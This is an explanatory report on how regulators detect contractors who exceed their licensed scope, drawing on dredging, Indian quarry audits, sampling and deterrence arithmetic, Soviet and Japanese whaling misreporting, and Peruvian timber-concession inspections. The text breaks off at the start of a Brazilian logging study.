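# Detecting contractors who exceed their authorised scope when they profit from doing more

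## What a scope violation is and how an overseer can find one

A scope violation is work that a contractor does, or charges for, beyond what it had permission to do. Dredging for sand and gravel gives a plain example. In April 2025 the regulator for English waters, the Marine Management Organisation, in *Marine aggregate extraction, saltmarsh footbridge and research project all given green light*, announced a licence for Hanson Aggregates Marine to dredge Area 1806, a stretch of seabed south-southeast of Beachy Head. Hanson may take at most 1 million tonnes in any 12-month period, and 15 million tonnes over the 15 years of the licence. The construction industry buys the material, so income rises with every tonne, and the tonne after the millionth sells as well as the one before it. (The announcement concerns a new licence and reports no breach by Hanson.)

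The Marine Management Organisation is the *overseer* here, the body that sets a contractor's limits and checks that the contractor keeps to them. Customers, commissions and courts can also be overseers. Hanson is the *contractor*, meaning anyone authorised to do work within limits, including licence holders, concession holders and suppliers. The *scope* is which acts the contractor may do, on which targets, where and when. The *quota* is the numerical part of the scope, here the million tonnes.

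An overseer needs different evidence to check the quota than to check the rest of the scope. A dredger that works outside Area 1806 for an hour violates its scope even if the year's total is far below the maximum, and even perfect cargo weights would not reveal the violation. The quota applies to "any 12-month period", which prevents a company from taking most of one calendar year's tonnage in the autumn and most of the next year's in the spring. An overseer can enforce this rolling limit only with dated records.

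### Two kinds of over-delivery

*Actual over-delivery* is doing more than the overseer authorised. The contractor hides it by recording too little, as Soviet whaling fleets did when they exceeded their quotas. *Billed over-delivery* is charging for more than the contractor did or the customer owed, and the record overstates the amount.

Stone quarries in the Indian state of Jharkhand are an example of the first kind. The Comptroller and Auditor General of India's *Report No. 4 of 2025* (2025) compares how much stone the holders of nine quarry leases reported digging with the size of the holes they left. The auditor estimated that they had dug about 12.8 million cubic metres between January 2012 and September 2023, but they had reported 5.3 million.

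The 7.5 million cubic metres that the auditor labels "excess" is the difference between the volume lessees dug and the volume they reported. Some of it may have been within scope, because a lessee who owes royalty on its stone has a reason to under-report even what it was entitled to take. Other measurements show that lessees exceeded their scope. Pits went 2.5 to 50 metres deeper than the approved plans allowed, and at 14 leases the digging covered 15.44 hectares beyond the lease boundary.

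Debris clearance after disasters in the United States is vulnerable to the second kind. Hauliers commonly measure their loads in cubic yards. A book on debris operations from the National Academies Press describes how a monitor documents each load on a ticket, while an inspector in a tower looks into the truck bed and records a lower volume for any truck that arrives part-full. Without this inspection, a haulier can get a ticket for a full load when the truck is half empty.

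In billed over-delivery, the contractor's books contain an entry for work that was not done, so the overseer starts from the entry and looks for the work. Actual over-delivery is work done without an entry, so the overseer has to start somewhere other than the books.

Some cases fall awkwardly in between. At Chatania Mines, one of the nine quarries, the lessee reported 211,000 cubic metres, but the auditor estimated that only 192,000 came from the pit inside the lease and attributed the other 19,000 to ground outside the boundary. That stone was recorded in the books as if it had come from the lease.

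### Intent, error and unclear rules

Work beyond the authorised scope doesn't prove that the contractor planned to cheat. *AS 2315*, the audit sampling standard of the US Public Company Accounting Oversight Board (PCAOB), tells auditors to ask whether a misstatement came from error, fraud, carelessness or a misunderstanding of instructions. The cause affects what they do next, because a slip may be limited to the entry where they found it, while fraud casts doubt on entries that nobody has checked yet.

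Mining lessees in Jharkhand could easily have been honestly confused about what their leases allowed. The mining plans for 47 of 63 leases in the audit gave wrong coordinates for the boundary pillars. The Comptroller and Auditor General of India (2025) also faults the state's mining department for amending its rules on granting and renewing leases four times between March 2017 and September 2020, which left their meaning ambiguous. A lessee who mines a few metres past a boundary has a fair defence if the official papers put that boundary in the wrong place.

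Honest error is a poor defence for Jai Shankar Stone Works. Its lease covered 0.713 hectares, and the auditor found another 2.98 hectares of digging outside it. The pit was 39.6 metres deep, against a permitted 15. The lessee reported 80,000 of an estimated 1.33 million cubic metres. Satellite images from 2018 and 2022 show that it had begun to fill in part of the excavation, which the auditor interpreted as an attempt to avoid detection. The size of the excess and the apparent concealment both point to intent. The pattern of underreporting does too, because honest errors should sometimes overstate the volume, and the reported figure was too low at all 13 quarries where the auditor could estimate volumes.

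Some overseers set a tolerance so that they have to prove only how far a contractor exceeded the limit, not whether it was intentional. In a separate audit of mining receipts, the Comptroller and Auditor General of India cites a rule under which a lessee who digs more than 25 per cent over the permitted quantity owes ten times the royalty on the whole excess. A lessee with permission for 100,000 tonnes who takes 126,000 would pay the tenfold rate on all 26,000. However, a lessee could deliberately dig 24 per cent over the limit and avoid that rate.

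### Four kinds of evidence

*Requirements*, part of the US Government Accountability Office's auditing standards, divides evidence into physical, documentary and testimonial. For scope violations, it helps to divide the documents further by who controls them. An overseer can then use the contractor's record, an independent record, the physical result of the work, and direct observation of the work in progress.

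The *contractor's record* is any log, invoice or database that the contractor makes or can change. It is cheap and usually the most detailed account available. An overseer needs it to detect billed over-delivery because it contains the claims that may be false, but on its own it shows only what the contractor claims. An overseer can ask for a *tamper-evident log*, a record built so that later deletion or alteration can be shown mathematically, but this protects only existing entries and does not reveal work that the contractor never entered.

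An *independent record* of a contractor's activity is one that the contractor neither makes nor can change. The Crown Estate's *Electronic Monitoring System Annual Report 2021* (2022) describes an example, a sealed black box that the Crown Estate, as owner of the seabed, requires on every vessel dredging under its agreements around England and Wales. The box has an acoustic sensor and its own GPS receiver, separate from the ship's navigation. It has no off switch, and a crew can power it down only with a time-limited code. It logs the date, time and position every ten seconds.

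In 2021 the boxes recorded 14,944 hours of dredging. Indications of unauthorised work led to 15 irregularity notices, and investigators concluded that 3 hours and 15 minutes of dredging had broken the rules. Of that time, 1 hour and 12 minutes was outside the licensed boundaries and the rest was in exclusion zones within them. The violations made up about 0.02 per cent of the recorded hours, which is a very good result if the record is complete.

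The box's record was nearly complete, but for 315 hours, almost a hundred times as long as the violations lasted, vessels were at sea and able to dredge while it logged nothing, usually because of a fault. The Crown Estate checked these gaps against ship-tracking signals, deck logs and sworn-type statements from ships' masters, and found no evidence of unauthorised dredging. But contractors keep the deck logs, so for part of those hours the independent check may have relied on the contractor's own account. The box also can't weigh cargo, so an overseer can use it to place a ship inside Area 1806 at a given minute, but not to check whether the year's cargo came to 900,000 tonnes or 1.1 million.

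Where the work leaves a *physical result*, that result can fill that kind of gap. In Jharkhand the auditor's team measured each pit's depth by dropping a stone on a rope, multiplied it by the pit's area from satellite images, and subtracted the rock still standing in slopes and haul roads. The Birsa Institute of Technology in Sindri then built three-dimensional models of the same pits. For the nine leases, its estimate of the excess differed from the auditor's by under 2 per cent.

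A *back-check* is a second measurement that someone else makes to test the first auditor or inspector. This one was weaker than the close agreement suggests, because the college used depths, angles and boundary files that the auditor had supplied. A wrong rope measurement would have affected both estimates. The agreement is good evidence that the volume calculation was sound, but weaker evidence that the depths were correct.

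A lot of work leaves no hole, and where there is one, it also doesn't show who dug it or when. Two neighbouring lessees in Palamu district had a shared area of digging outside their leases, and the auditor could give only one combined figure for it. Older leases without a production history were hard to assess, which is partly why the auditor estimated volumes at only 13 of the 63.

*Direct observation*, as from the debris tower, can settle who did what because the observer sees the work as it happens. But it needs competent observers. The US Department of Homeland Security's inspector general (DHS OIG, 2018) reviewed debris operations where, according to local officials, contractors did the monitoring. It found that federal, state and local bodies gave these contractors little or no oversight, and that the contractors' employees lacked adequate training to monitor. Observation also covers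 only the hours when the observer is present, and people may behave differently when they know they are being watched.

### How many entries to check

Overseers rarely have the staff to check everything, so they sample. Suppose a contractor submits N entries, of which d are false, and the overseer picks n at random and checks each one properly. Any single false entry escapes the sample with probability 1 − n/N. For the overseer to find nothing, all d of them must escape. The *detection probability*, the chance that the checks turn up at least one violation when there are some, is therefore about

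1 − (1 − n/N)^d

If 10 entries in a list of 1,000 are false, an overseer who checks 50 at random has a 1 − 0.95^10, or about 40 per cent, chance of finding at least one of them. To raise that chance to 95 per cent, the overseer needs to check about 259 entries, about a quarter of the list.

The formula is approximate because the overseer never draws the same entry twice, so the escapes are not quite independent. The error is tiny, and in the example here the exact method reduces the sample by only one entry. The International Atomic Energy Agency, whose inspectors sample declared nuclear material, also uses an approximation to set its sample sizes. *Comparison of an Exact to an Approximate Sample Size Calculation* finds that the exact method never reduces the sample by more than three items in any case relevant to those inspections.

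The chance of detection depends heavily on the number of false entries. If the contractor puts all its excess into one large false entry, d is 1 and fifty checks have a 5 per cent chance of hitting it. If it spreads the same excess over a hundred small ones, the chance is above 99 per cent. A contractor who understands this will make a few large false entries. Auditors can counter this by following PCAOB's standard, under which they should examine every item large enough to matter by itself and sample only from the rest.

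Two conditions are easy to miss. First, the selection must really be random. *Applications of Inspection Games* (Avenhaus, 2004) discusses ticket inspection on Munich's public transport, where habitual fare-dodgers often recognise the inspectors before they can check anyone. Second, the inspector must identify a false entry when checking it. If an inspector spots only half of the false entries examined, fifty checks in the example have about a 22 per cent chance of finding at least one, instead of 40 per cent.

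The same arithmetic shows how much Jharkhand reduced its chance of catching violators by neglecting its own rules. Since 1986 the mining department had told its field offices to measure at least 20 per cent of leases every year, and to have officers re-measure a tenth of those as a back-check. In the audited districts, the department measured between 0.68 and 3.17 per cent of leases during 2017–22. If a district had ten violators and chose leases at random, measuring 20 per cent of leases would give it an 89 per cent chance of catching at least one violator. Measuring 3.17 per cent would give it a chance of about 28 per cent, and measuring 0.68 per cent a chance of about 7 per cent.

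### Work that never reaches the list

All of this assumes the violation is on the list. A record has *accuracy* if its entries are true, and *completeness* if everything that happened has an entry. Sampling from the contractor's own list can test its accuracy but not its completeness.

Suppose a contractor does 1,200 jobs, records 1,000 of them accurately and leaves out the other 200. The overseer could check all 1,000 entries and find every one correct. Because no entry is false, d is zero and so is the detection probability, however many staff do the checking. PCAOB likewise says that an auditor of company accounts cannot find omitted items by sampling the recorded ones, and has to select from a source that includes them. To look for unrecorded sales, for instance, the auditor can start from shipping documents and check whether each shipment has a matching recorded sale.

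Suppose the overseer instead has an independent list of the 1,200 jobs, say from a weighbridge that every lorry must cross. If the overseer compares twenty random entries from that list with the contractor's record, the chance of finding at least one of the missing jobs is about 97 per cent. Checking a thousand entries from the contractor's record would find none of them, because the missing jobs aren't in it.

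The auditor in Jharkhand ran a test of this kind. It took weighbridge reports from seven dealers in stone chips and looked for the matching transit permits in the state's database. It found no permit in 85 per cent of cases. The dealers are not entirely neutral, since some may have welcomed cheap stone, but buyers have their own reasons to want an accurate weight.

Excess work is much harder to detect than billing for work that was never done. A contractor has to list a false claim to be paid for it, so an overseer can find it by ordinary sampling. A contractor who does too much leaves the extra work off the list, so sampling the list won't find it.

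### When the threat of a check is enough

An overseer need not catch every violation if the prospect of being caught makes violations a bad bet. *Timely inspection and deterrence* describes deterrence in these terms: inspections deter when the gain a party can expect from breaking the rules is smaller than the gain from keeping them. Let g be what the contractor gains from a violation that nobody detects, F what it loses if the overseer catches it, and p the detection probability. The violation has an expected value of (1 − p)g − pF. That is negative, and the contractor does better to comply, when

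p > g/(g + F)

Avenhaus derives an equivalent condition for states under arms-control inspection. With g = 100 and F = 400, the threshold is 100/500, or 20 per cent. F has to be the net loss, so if the contractor pays a fine of 400 but keeps the 100 it made, F is 300 and the threshold rises to 25 per cent.

Deterring a contractor can take far fewer checks than detecting a violation with near certainty. In the list of 1,000 entries with 10 false ones, about 23 random checks give a detection probability above 20 per cent, while 95 per cent takes 259. If the contractor puts all the false content into one entry, the overseer needs more than 200 checks to pass 20 per cent.

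When checks are rare, a penalty must be many times the gain from cheating to deter it. A quarry lessee with a 3.17 per cent chance of being measured breaks even on cheating if the penalty is about 31 times the gain. If the chance is 0.68 per cent, the lessee breaks even at about 146 times the gain. Deterrence depends on the penalty the lessee expects to pay, and the Comptroller and Auditor General found that Jharkhand had not recovered ₹2.05 billion in penalties from its lessees.

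False accusations also raise the threshold. If an honest contractor faces a probability α of a false alarm that costs it c, compliance has an expected cost of αc, and Avenhaus's condition becomes p > (g + αc)/(g + F). With α at 10 per cent and c at 100, the threshold in the example rises from 20 to 22 per cent.

The condition holds only for a contractor who weighs expected gain and loss and has a fair idea of the probability of detection, p. It is of little use for the lessee who misread a boundary. It also treats p as fixed, although the overseer affects it by choosing how hard to look. According to Spengler, the economist Gary Becker argued in 1968 that a very high penalty combined with very little detection effort deters best, and George Tsebelis replied that this follows only if the probability of detection does not depend on what the inspector stands to gain.

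Avenhaus's ticket game illustrates the objection. In equilibrium, the operator checks passengers at a rate equal to the fare divided by the fine, so doubling the fine halves the rate of checks. The share of passengers who dodge the fare equals the cost of a check divided by the fine, and it never reaches zero. If everyone paid, inspectors would cost money and bring in nothing, so the operator would have reason to withdraw them, and dodging would pay again. For arms control, Avenhaus finds that the inspector can avoid this problem by committing to checks in advance and credibly announcing how strict they will be. The inspected state then does best to comply, provided that the inspector keeps checking after years of finding nothing.

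## Soviet whaling fleets that exceeded their quotas

Governments created the International Whaling Commission (IWC) under a 1946 convention to manage commercial whaling. It set catch limits, minimum lengths, seasons and closed areas, and banned the hunting of some species. It had no observers on the ships until 1972 and relied on the catch figures that whaling countries sent in. The Soviet Union signed the convention, but from 1948 its fleets killed roughly 180,000 whales that it did not report.

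In this case, the overseer is the International Whaling Commission (IWC) and the contractor is the Soviet state, which owned the ships, paid the crews and compiled the catch reports. A typical fleet had up to 25 catcher boats that hunted the whales and one factory ship where the crew butchered them.

### Targets that rose with the catch

*Soviet Illegal Whaling* (Ivashchenko, Clapham and Brownell, 2011) reconstructs how the industry worked from formerly secret reports and interviews with former whalers and biologists. The state planning committee set five-year, annual and monthly production targets. Crews earned a bonus of 25 per cent of their salary for meeting a target and 60 per cent for beating it by 20 per cent. Whaling paid some of the highest wages in the country. Captains who fell short of a target could lose their rank, and workers with poor ratings lost their place on the next voyage.

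Soviet planners usually raised a whaling fleet's target after a good season. The *Sovetskaya Rossia* fleet had a target of 128,500 tons of whale for 1961–62 and took about 141,900. Its target for the following season was 138,150 tons, so repeating the previous catch would have beaten the plan by less than 3 per cent. The fleet took about 154,000 tons. Its separate target for the North Pacific almost doubled between 1962 and 1963. The planners did not follow one formula, and in some years the new target had no obvious connection with the last catch. But until whales became scarce, crews generally had to kill more each year to earn the same bonus.

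Rising targets can also encourage workers to hold back to keep next year's plan easy. Monthly bonuses worked against this because a very good January did not increase February's bonus, so crews had no reason to slow down.

The planners measured output as the weight of whales caught, which crews calculated from the whales' lengths using a table. A carcass that rotted during a long tow counted in full, even if the crew threw it overboard, and a whale that the IWC protected counted as much as any other.

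In 1967 the *Dalniy Vostok* fleet missed its August target. In September it entered the Okhotsk Sea, killed 126 North Pacific right whales, a protected species, and beat that month's output target by 69 per cent. The fleet's inspectors wrote that it would have missed the yearly plan if it had strictly followed the whaling regulations. This is good evidence that the targets caused the violations, because the inspectors were writing a secret report for their own ministry and had no foreign audience to persuade.

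### From the ship to the statistics bureau

For each whale, the catcher's crew recorded the species and the time and position of the kill on a form called a whale passport. On the deck of the factory ship, someone, usually a scientist, added the sex, the length and any sign of pregnancy or milk. A seaman entered similar details in a journal. These entries were mostly true, since nobody outside the Soviet system would see them.

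The national whaling inspector and the Engineer of Whaling, an officer who plotted the catches on a map, then prepared a second version every day or week. They deleted protected species or recorded them as legal ones. They also deleted calves, nursing mothers and whales far below the minimum length, and sometimes added half a metre or a metre to the recorded length of whales that were only slightly too short. They left in a few violations to make the data look realistic.

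At the end of the season they edited the whole set again, sometimes with the fleet's scientists, and sent it to the Ministry of Fisheries in Moscow. The ministry reconciled the figures from all the fleets and passed them to the Bureau of International Whaling Statistics, which kept the IWC's catch data. Dmitriy Tormosov, a biologist who had served as an inspector, recalled that fleets sometimes sent false data to the bureau directly. Other former whalers disagreed, and Ivashchenko and colleagues find the whalers' account more likely, because someone had to make sure the combined total stayed within the quota.

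The convention required a national inspector on every factory ship, and the Soviet Union formally complied. But the inspectors worked for the ministry that ran the fleets, and they received all the production bonuses. In their 1967 report, the *Dalniy Vostok* inspectors described their main task as helping to fulfil the plan and reducing violations of the whaling rules.

Some inspectors did object. In 1968 the inspector with the *Vladivostok* fleet cabled Moscow that the captain was hunting bowhead whales, another protected species. The captain carried on for two weeks before the ministry ordered him to stop. The inspector's report lists 869 whales caught illegally, for which the ministry issued 91 fines to 21 people, totalling 1,540 roubles, or about 73 roubles per person. The average salary in one fleet was 3,600 roubles a year before bonuses, so a 25 per cent bonus over a full year would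 have been worth 900 roubles. The ministry knew about hundreds of violations, but its fines were far too small to make them unprofitable.

The Soviet authorities kept true catch records because their biologists needed them to estimate whale populations and predict where the fleets would find whales. The authorities classified all of these records as secret, along with doctoral dissertations that used them.

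### What the fleets killed and what they reported

The Soviet Union killed at least 338,336 whales in the Southern Hemisphere, mostly in the Antarctic, but reported about 185,800. Ivashchenko, Clapham and Brownell's *Soviet catches of whales in the North Pacific* (2013) counts at least 190,183 whales killed there between 1948 and 1979, compared with 169,638 reported. Including an estimate for sperm whales in years without true records raises the total to 195,783.

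| Species | Antarctic, reported | Antarctic, killed | North Pacific, reported | North Pacific, killed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Humpback | 2,710 | 48,721 | 4,680 | 7,334 |
| Sperm | 74,834 | 116,147 | 132,505 | 153,686 |
| Blue | 3,651 | 13,035 | 858 | 1,621 |
| Right | 4 | 3,368 | 11 | 681 |
| Sei | 33,001 | 59,327 | 11,363 | 7,698 |
| Fin | 52,931 | 44,960 | 15,445 | 14,167 |

In the Antarctic, the Soviet Union reported about one in every 18 humpbacks it killed, the smallest share for any species it killed in large numbers.

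By contrast, the Soviet Union reported more fin whales in both oceans, and more sei whales in the North Pacific, than its fleets had killed. Officials had deleted other whales from the catch reports, but they still had to account for the oil and meat that the factory ships brought home. They did this by inventing catches of fin and sei whales, which were legal to take in most cases. The 1967 inspectors noted blue whales recorded as fin whales, and right whales each recorded as two humpbacks. For the same reason, officials recorded some undersized female sperm whales as larger males, which yield more oil.

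Because of these invented whales, the difference between the total catch and the total reported understates the misreporting. In the North Pacific that difference is about 20,500 whales, but a count by species shows that at least 25,500 were left out of the reports and about 5,000 were made up. Checking a sample of the reported fin whales would have done little to expose the invented ones, because a crew could butcher a whale in about half an hour and leave little to see.

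### Why suspicion led to nothing

The IWC had reason to distrust its figures but took no action. According to the record of its 1965 meeting, it had "massive evidence" that whalers were violating the minimum length limit for sperm whales on a large scale. Clapham and Ivashchenko (2016), in *Stretching the truth*, note that the record does not describe this evidence or name the countries suspected. One clue was that Japan and others were getting relatively little oil per whale, as would be expected if many of the whales were undersized.

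Soviet fleets killed almost 25,000 humpbacks south of Australia and New Zealand in two seasons between 1959 and 1961, and the shore whaling stations in both countries had to close for lack of whales. The collapse in humpback numbers was physical evidence that catches had far exceeded the quotas, but it couldn't show whose ships were responsible.

To settle that, the IWC needed people on the ships. Norway proposed international observers in 1955, but the Soviet Union resisted them for years. The IWC also had no enforcement powers, as a news article in Science notes, so even a well-founded accusation might have changed little. According to the editors' foreword to *The Truth About Soviet Whaling* (2008), a memoir by the Soviet whale biologist Alfred Berzin, some scientists at the IWC suspected unreported killing, but none imagined its scale.

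### Observers from 1972

The International Observer Scheme finally put foreign observers on factory ships in 1972. The agreement allowed them to watch operations freely, determine the species, size, sex and number of whales, and examine all the records.

Reporting seems to have improved. *What's the catch?* (Ivashchenko and Clapham, 2015) found that the North Pacific sperm whale data the Soviet Union sent to the IWC for 1973 and 1974 were identical to those in its secret reports, although crews could still have left whales out of both. The IWC had also cut the minimum length for sperm whales from 11.6 to 9.2 metres in 1972, which left whalers with fewer violations to hide, so it is hard to say how much of the improvement came from the observers.

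Some falsification continued. Three former Soviet whale researchers, Mikhalev, Savusin and Bushuev, told the IWC's scientific committee in 2009 that the *Sovetskaya Ukraina* fleet had falsified its minke whale catches with Japanese observers on board. For example, the crew might kill three minke whales and record two larger ones. They called the unrecorded animals "green whales". They also recorded "air whales", which they had never caught, to meet targets for particular areas or to make the recorded catch match the amount of product.

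The fleet still had an incentive to exceed its quota. The ministry calculated its production target from a table of weights that made no allowance for thin or rotten whales, so a fleet that kept to its quota struggled to meet the target. The crew also did not want to report too much, in case the ministry raised the next year's target. The evidence covers only this fleet, although the three researchers thought the practice was probably common in others.

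The choice of observers was a large part of the problem. All observers on Soviet fleets came from the Japanese whaling industry, and Japan was buying whale meat from Soviet ships, so some of them had an interest in ignoring violations. Soviet and Japanese whalers were in effect monitoring each other. A single observer also couldn't stay on deck day and night. Clapham told The Japan Times (2016) that officers sometimes invited the observer to drink in a cabin when an illegal whale was about to be brought aboard.

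Observers without these ties could also fail if the whalers controlled their access. Between 1976 and 1986 the United States had two observers, both biologists fluent in Japanese, at Japan's coastal whaling stations. Their supervisor, Tillman, wrote that the industry sent them to the wrong station or lied about when catches would arrive, and that they were lucky to see half the landings in a season.

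Lars Walløe, a whale scientist at the University of Oslo, told Science that whalers have less incentive to deceive now that they hunt for meat instead of oil. The Soviet case gives this only limited support, because crews earned bonuses by weight whether or not anyone wanted the product. A similar plan for meat would have created the same pressure.

### How the true figures came out

In November 1993, Alexei Yablokov, science adviser to the Russian president Boris Yeltsin, told about 1,500 marine mammal scientists at a conference in Galveston, Texas, that the Soviet Union had run a worldwide campaign of illegal whaling. The campaign had begun 45 years earlier, and the International Whaling Commission's own checks had not uncovered it.

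Yablokov could announce the campaign, but correcting the figures required the original data, much of which was gone. Under Soviet rules, research institutes destroyed the whale passports a few months after each voyage, usually by burning them. Tormosov thought this an unacceptable waste and secretly kept more than 57,000 of them, mostly from the *Yuriy Dolgorukiy* fleet, covering 15 years of whaling. Other biologists preserved data at considerable personal risk. According to the foreword to Berzin's memoir, former supporters of the illegal whaling destroyed some of what remained.

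Researchers later found secret reports from the North Pacific fleets in public archives, including the State Archive of the Primorskiy Region in Vladivostok, but the reports did not always agree. For the *Dalniy Vostok* fleet in 1967, the production report lists 4,785 whales, none of them blue, right or gray. The scientific and inspectors' reports list 5,097, including 43 blue, 132 right and 124 gray whales. It is unclear why anyone would falsify a secret report. Where reports conflict, Ivashchenko and colleagues use the scientific and inspectors' figures, because people who had worked with the fleets told them those were the true ones.

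Japanese scientists questioned some of the corrected data, arguing that no crew could have processed so many whales in the time. Ivashchenko and colleagues answer that Soviet crews often stripped off the blubber and discarded the rest, which let the largest factory ships process up to 100 humpbacks a day. The IWC has since accepted the corrected figures as its official record.

### Testing Japan's figures against Soviet ones

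The true Soviet data also gave researchers an independent record for checking Japan's reports. Before 1972, whalers could not legally take sperm whales shorter than 11.6 metres, and few females grow that long. Soviet fleets killed sperm whales of any length and recorded the real lengths internally, so their catch gives a rough picture of the whales present. A Japanese fleet in the same waters should have encountered a similar mix of whales.

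Ivashchenko and Clapham compared Japanese and Soviet catches in the North Pacific for 1968 and 1969. Japan reported 1,568 females, of which 1,525 (97.3 per cent) were of legal length. The Soviet fleets killed 12,578 females, of which 824 (6.6 per cent) were of legal length.

The percentages alone don't prove that Japan cheated, because a fleet that obeyed the rule by passing over small females would also report nearly all of its catch as legal. Comparing how many large females each country found for the same effort gives stronger evidence. The study measured effort in catcher-days, the number of catcher boats multiplied by the number of days on which the fleet caught sperm whales. Japan reported seven to nine times as many legal-sized females per catcher-day as the Soviet Union.

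Soviet crews had no reason to ignore large females, since they earned bonuses for weight. They also spent time on small whales that a law-abiding fleet would have left alone, which could account for part of the difference. But by the study's figures, Japanese boats caught about 2.8 sperm whales of both sexes per catcher-day in 1968, against 1.9 for Soviet boats. The Japanese boats would have had to pass over almost every small female and still catch more whales per day than the Soviet boats.

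The records for August 1969 make Japan's reported catches of legal-sized females even harder to believe. Two Japanese fleets worked part of the eastern North Pacific on 14 days that month and reported 461 females, 454 of them of legal length. The Soviet *Slava* fleet hunted in the same area from 1 to 20 August and killed 250 females, only eight of them of legal length. Soviet fleets had already been hunting there for months, and their scientists described scattered, nervous whales and many days without a catch. All the Soviet fleets in the study took 381 legal-sized females in the whole of 1969, fewer than the two Japanese fleets reported in those 14 days.

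A second test used Tormosov's data from the Southern Hemisphere. Clapham and Ivashchenko found that, from 1960 to 1971, 2.8 per cent of the females that the *Yuriy Dolgorukiy* fleet killed were of legal length, compared with 98.1 per cent of those that Japan reported. Japan reported that 88.5 per cent of its females measured between 11.6 and 12.0 metres, and Clapham and Ivashchenko call it inconceivable that so much of a catch would fall within that range.

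That argument is weaker than it looks. Of the 153 legal-sized females in the Soviet data, 129 were also in that band, so a fleet that took only legal females would have reported a similar cluster. But to take only legal females, gunners would have had to judge the length of swimming whales almost perfectly and find far more large females than there seem to have been, judging by the Soviet data.

Both studies also predicted that large females would become rarer in Japan's reported catch once observers arrived, and they did. In the Southern Hemisphere, the share of females at or above 11.6 metres fell from 98.1 to 9.1 per cent. But the minimum length was also cut, so even an honest fleet would have started to take smaller whales in 1972. Females of at least 12.5 metres are a better test, because they were still legal and still yielded the most oil. In the North Pacific, Japan reported 141 of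 them in 1969, when the Soviet fleets found two among 5,680. Japan reported only two for 1973 and 1974 together.

The comparisons are strong evidence that Japan's reported lengths were false on a large scale, but they cannot show which entries were false, who changed them, or whether Japan killed more whales than it reported. T. Kasuya, a Japanese biologist who had worked on the factory ships, told Ivashchenko and Clapham that the numbers and sexes were probably right, but that the lengths and reproductive status of females "certainly" were not. He also said that the biologists on board were not allowed to measure whales. Whales as long as those reported should have produced more oil than the ships brought home, and the study could not establish how the whalers dealt with the mismatch.

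Japan has said little in reply. In 1999 Japanese members of an IWC working group stated that the factory fleets' catch numbers were correct, which doesn't address the lengths. *Japan Falsified Whale Hunting Data in 1960's* (Morell, 2015) includes a personal response to the North Pacific study from Joji Morishita, a Japanese delegate to the IWC. He welcomed any scientific work to correct past catch reports, but he appeared to think that the study showed misreporting only by the Soviet Union. Retired staff of Japan's coastal whaling stations had kept true records that exposed falsification there, but by 2015 nobody had produced such records for the factory fleets.

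## Timber concessions in Peru checked by counting stumps

In the Peruvian Amazon, the government checks loggers' paperwork against the stumps they leave, which are usually still in the ground when an inspector arrives a year or two later. The overseer is OSINFOR, the national agency that inspects logging after the authorities have approved it. The contractors are concession holders, who have long-term contracts to log particular tracts of public land.

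### Papers for trees that do not exist

Before cutting, a concession holder files a plan that lists each tree it intends to fell, with the species, size and GPS coordinates. Once the authorities approve the plan, the total volume of the listed trees becomes the holder's quota. Every load that leaves the forest needs a transport paper, and officials deduct its volume from the quota. At a checkpoint or port, they can compare the load with its paper and the paper with the remaining quota.

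This system is weak because the contractor writes the list that the authorities use to calculate its quota. Suppose a plan lists 100 cedars containing 500 cubic metres of timber, but only 60 of them exist, containing 300. The contractor can fell the 60 real trees, illegally cut another 200 cubic metres in a national park, and bring that timber out using the transport papers for the 40 trees that don't exist. The plan, the transport papers and the loads all agree on 500 cubic metres, although an honest list would have allowed only 300.

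Amazon Watch, an advocacy group, describes this use of invented trees as one of several ways loggers exploit the rule that they must declare trees individually. A holder can also sell the spare papers to someone else instead of doing the illegal cutting itself. Transport permits have become "a tradable item", according to a study quoted in Mongabay's *Legal logging concessions drive illegal logging in Peru* (2014).

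This is actual over-delivery, but unlike the Soviet fleets' unreported whales, it leaves false entries that an overseer can sample. To get papers for illegal timber, a logger has to list a false tree with coordinates, and an inspector can go there and look.

### What an inspector does in the forest

The inspector chooses trees from the plan and walks to their coordinates. At each spot, the inspector records whether there is a standing tree, a stump or neither, and checks the species and size. The inspector then compares these findings with the extraction balance, an official account of how much timber has left the forest under the plan.

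| At the coordinates | Papers show the timber as moved | Papers show the timber as not moved |
|---|---|---|
| Stump | The papers fit | Timber may have left without papers |
| Standing tree | The papers covered other timber | The papers fit |
| Neither | The papers probably covered other timber | Someone could still use the papers for other timber |

If a tenth of the listed trees are invented, inspectors who check 30 entries at random have about a 96 per cent chance of finding at least one invented tree, by the sampling formula in the first section. They need a larger sample to estimate how much timber the false entries covered. Inspectors can announce their visits, because even with advance warning a concession holder can't produce a stump for a tree that never existed.

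One missing tree may be an honest mistake, since a GPS receiver can be several metres out under a dense canopy and a surveyor can copy a number wrongly. But if the papers show that timber from the missing tree left the forest, an honest holder should be able to point to a nearby stump of the right species and about the right size. If there isn't one, the timber probably came from elsewhere.

OSINFOR (2021) sets out an alert procedure for trees that do not exist. The inspector enters the findings within 24 hours of returning from the field. Within another 24 hours, a supervisor validates them and activates the alert, which goes to environmental prosecutors and the forest authorities. The procedure applies whether or not the papers show the timber as moved, but it is most useful when they don't, because the authorities can still block the unused quota.

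### How many concessions broke the rules

Matt Finer and colleagues analysed nine years of OSINFOR's data in *Scientific Reports* in 2014, when the Peruvian Amazon had 609 logging concessions. Amazon Conservation's *Logging Concessions Enable Illegal Logging Crisis in the Peruvian Amazon* (2014), a statement from Finer's own organisation, reports that 68 per cent of the concessions OSINFOR had inspected were cancelled or under investigation for major violations. Inspectors often found that a plan listed abundant timber, particularly cedar, but the stumps of the supposedly harvested trees were missing.

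The 68 per cent covers only inspected concessions, and some of those were still under investigation. The figure would overstate the sector-wide problem if inspectors went first to the holders they most suspected, but it could understate the problem if the worst concessions were the hardest to reach.

Another figure from the study depends less on how OSINFOR chose its inspections. Mongabay reports that the government had cancelled 30 per cent of all 609 concessions, or about 183, for breaches of forestry law. The holders of at least that share of concessions had therefore committed violations serious enough to lose their contracts. If OSINFOR had inspected all of the cancelled concessions, the two percentages together imply that it had inspected at least about 270 in total.

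Choosing which concessions to inspect by risk makes sense for an agency that wants to stop as much illegal logging as possible with few inspectors. OSINFOR's *Rendición de cuentas de titulares por cese en el cargo*, an accountability report, lists 11,070 cubic metres of unauthorised timber that the agency detected with a risk-based approach, 87 per cent of it in two regions, Loreto and Madre de Dios. But to learn how common violations are, the agency would also need to inspect some concessions at random.

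### Testing the lists against a forest inventory

Brazil has a similar system, in which an approved management plan gives a logger credits for a certain volume of each species. In a 2018 study in *Science Advances*, Pedro Brancalion of the University of São Paulo and colleagues checked the plans before going to the forest. They compared the volumes on logging permits in the eastern Amazon with RADAM, a national airborne radar survey from the 1970s that gave a rough, independent record of what should grow there.

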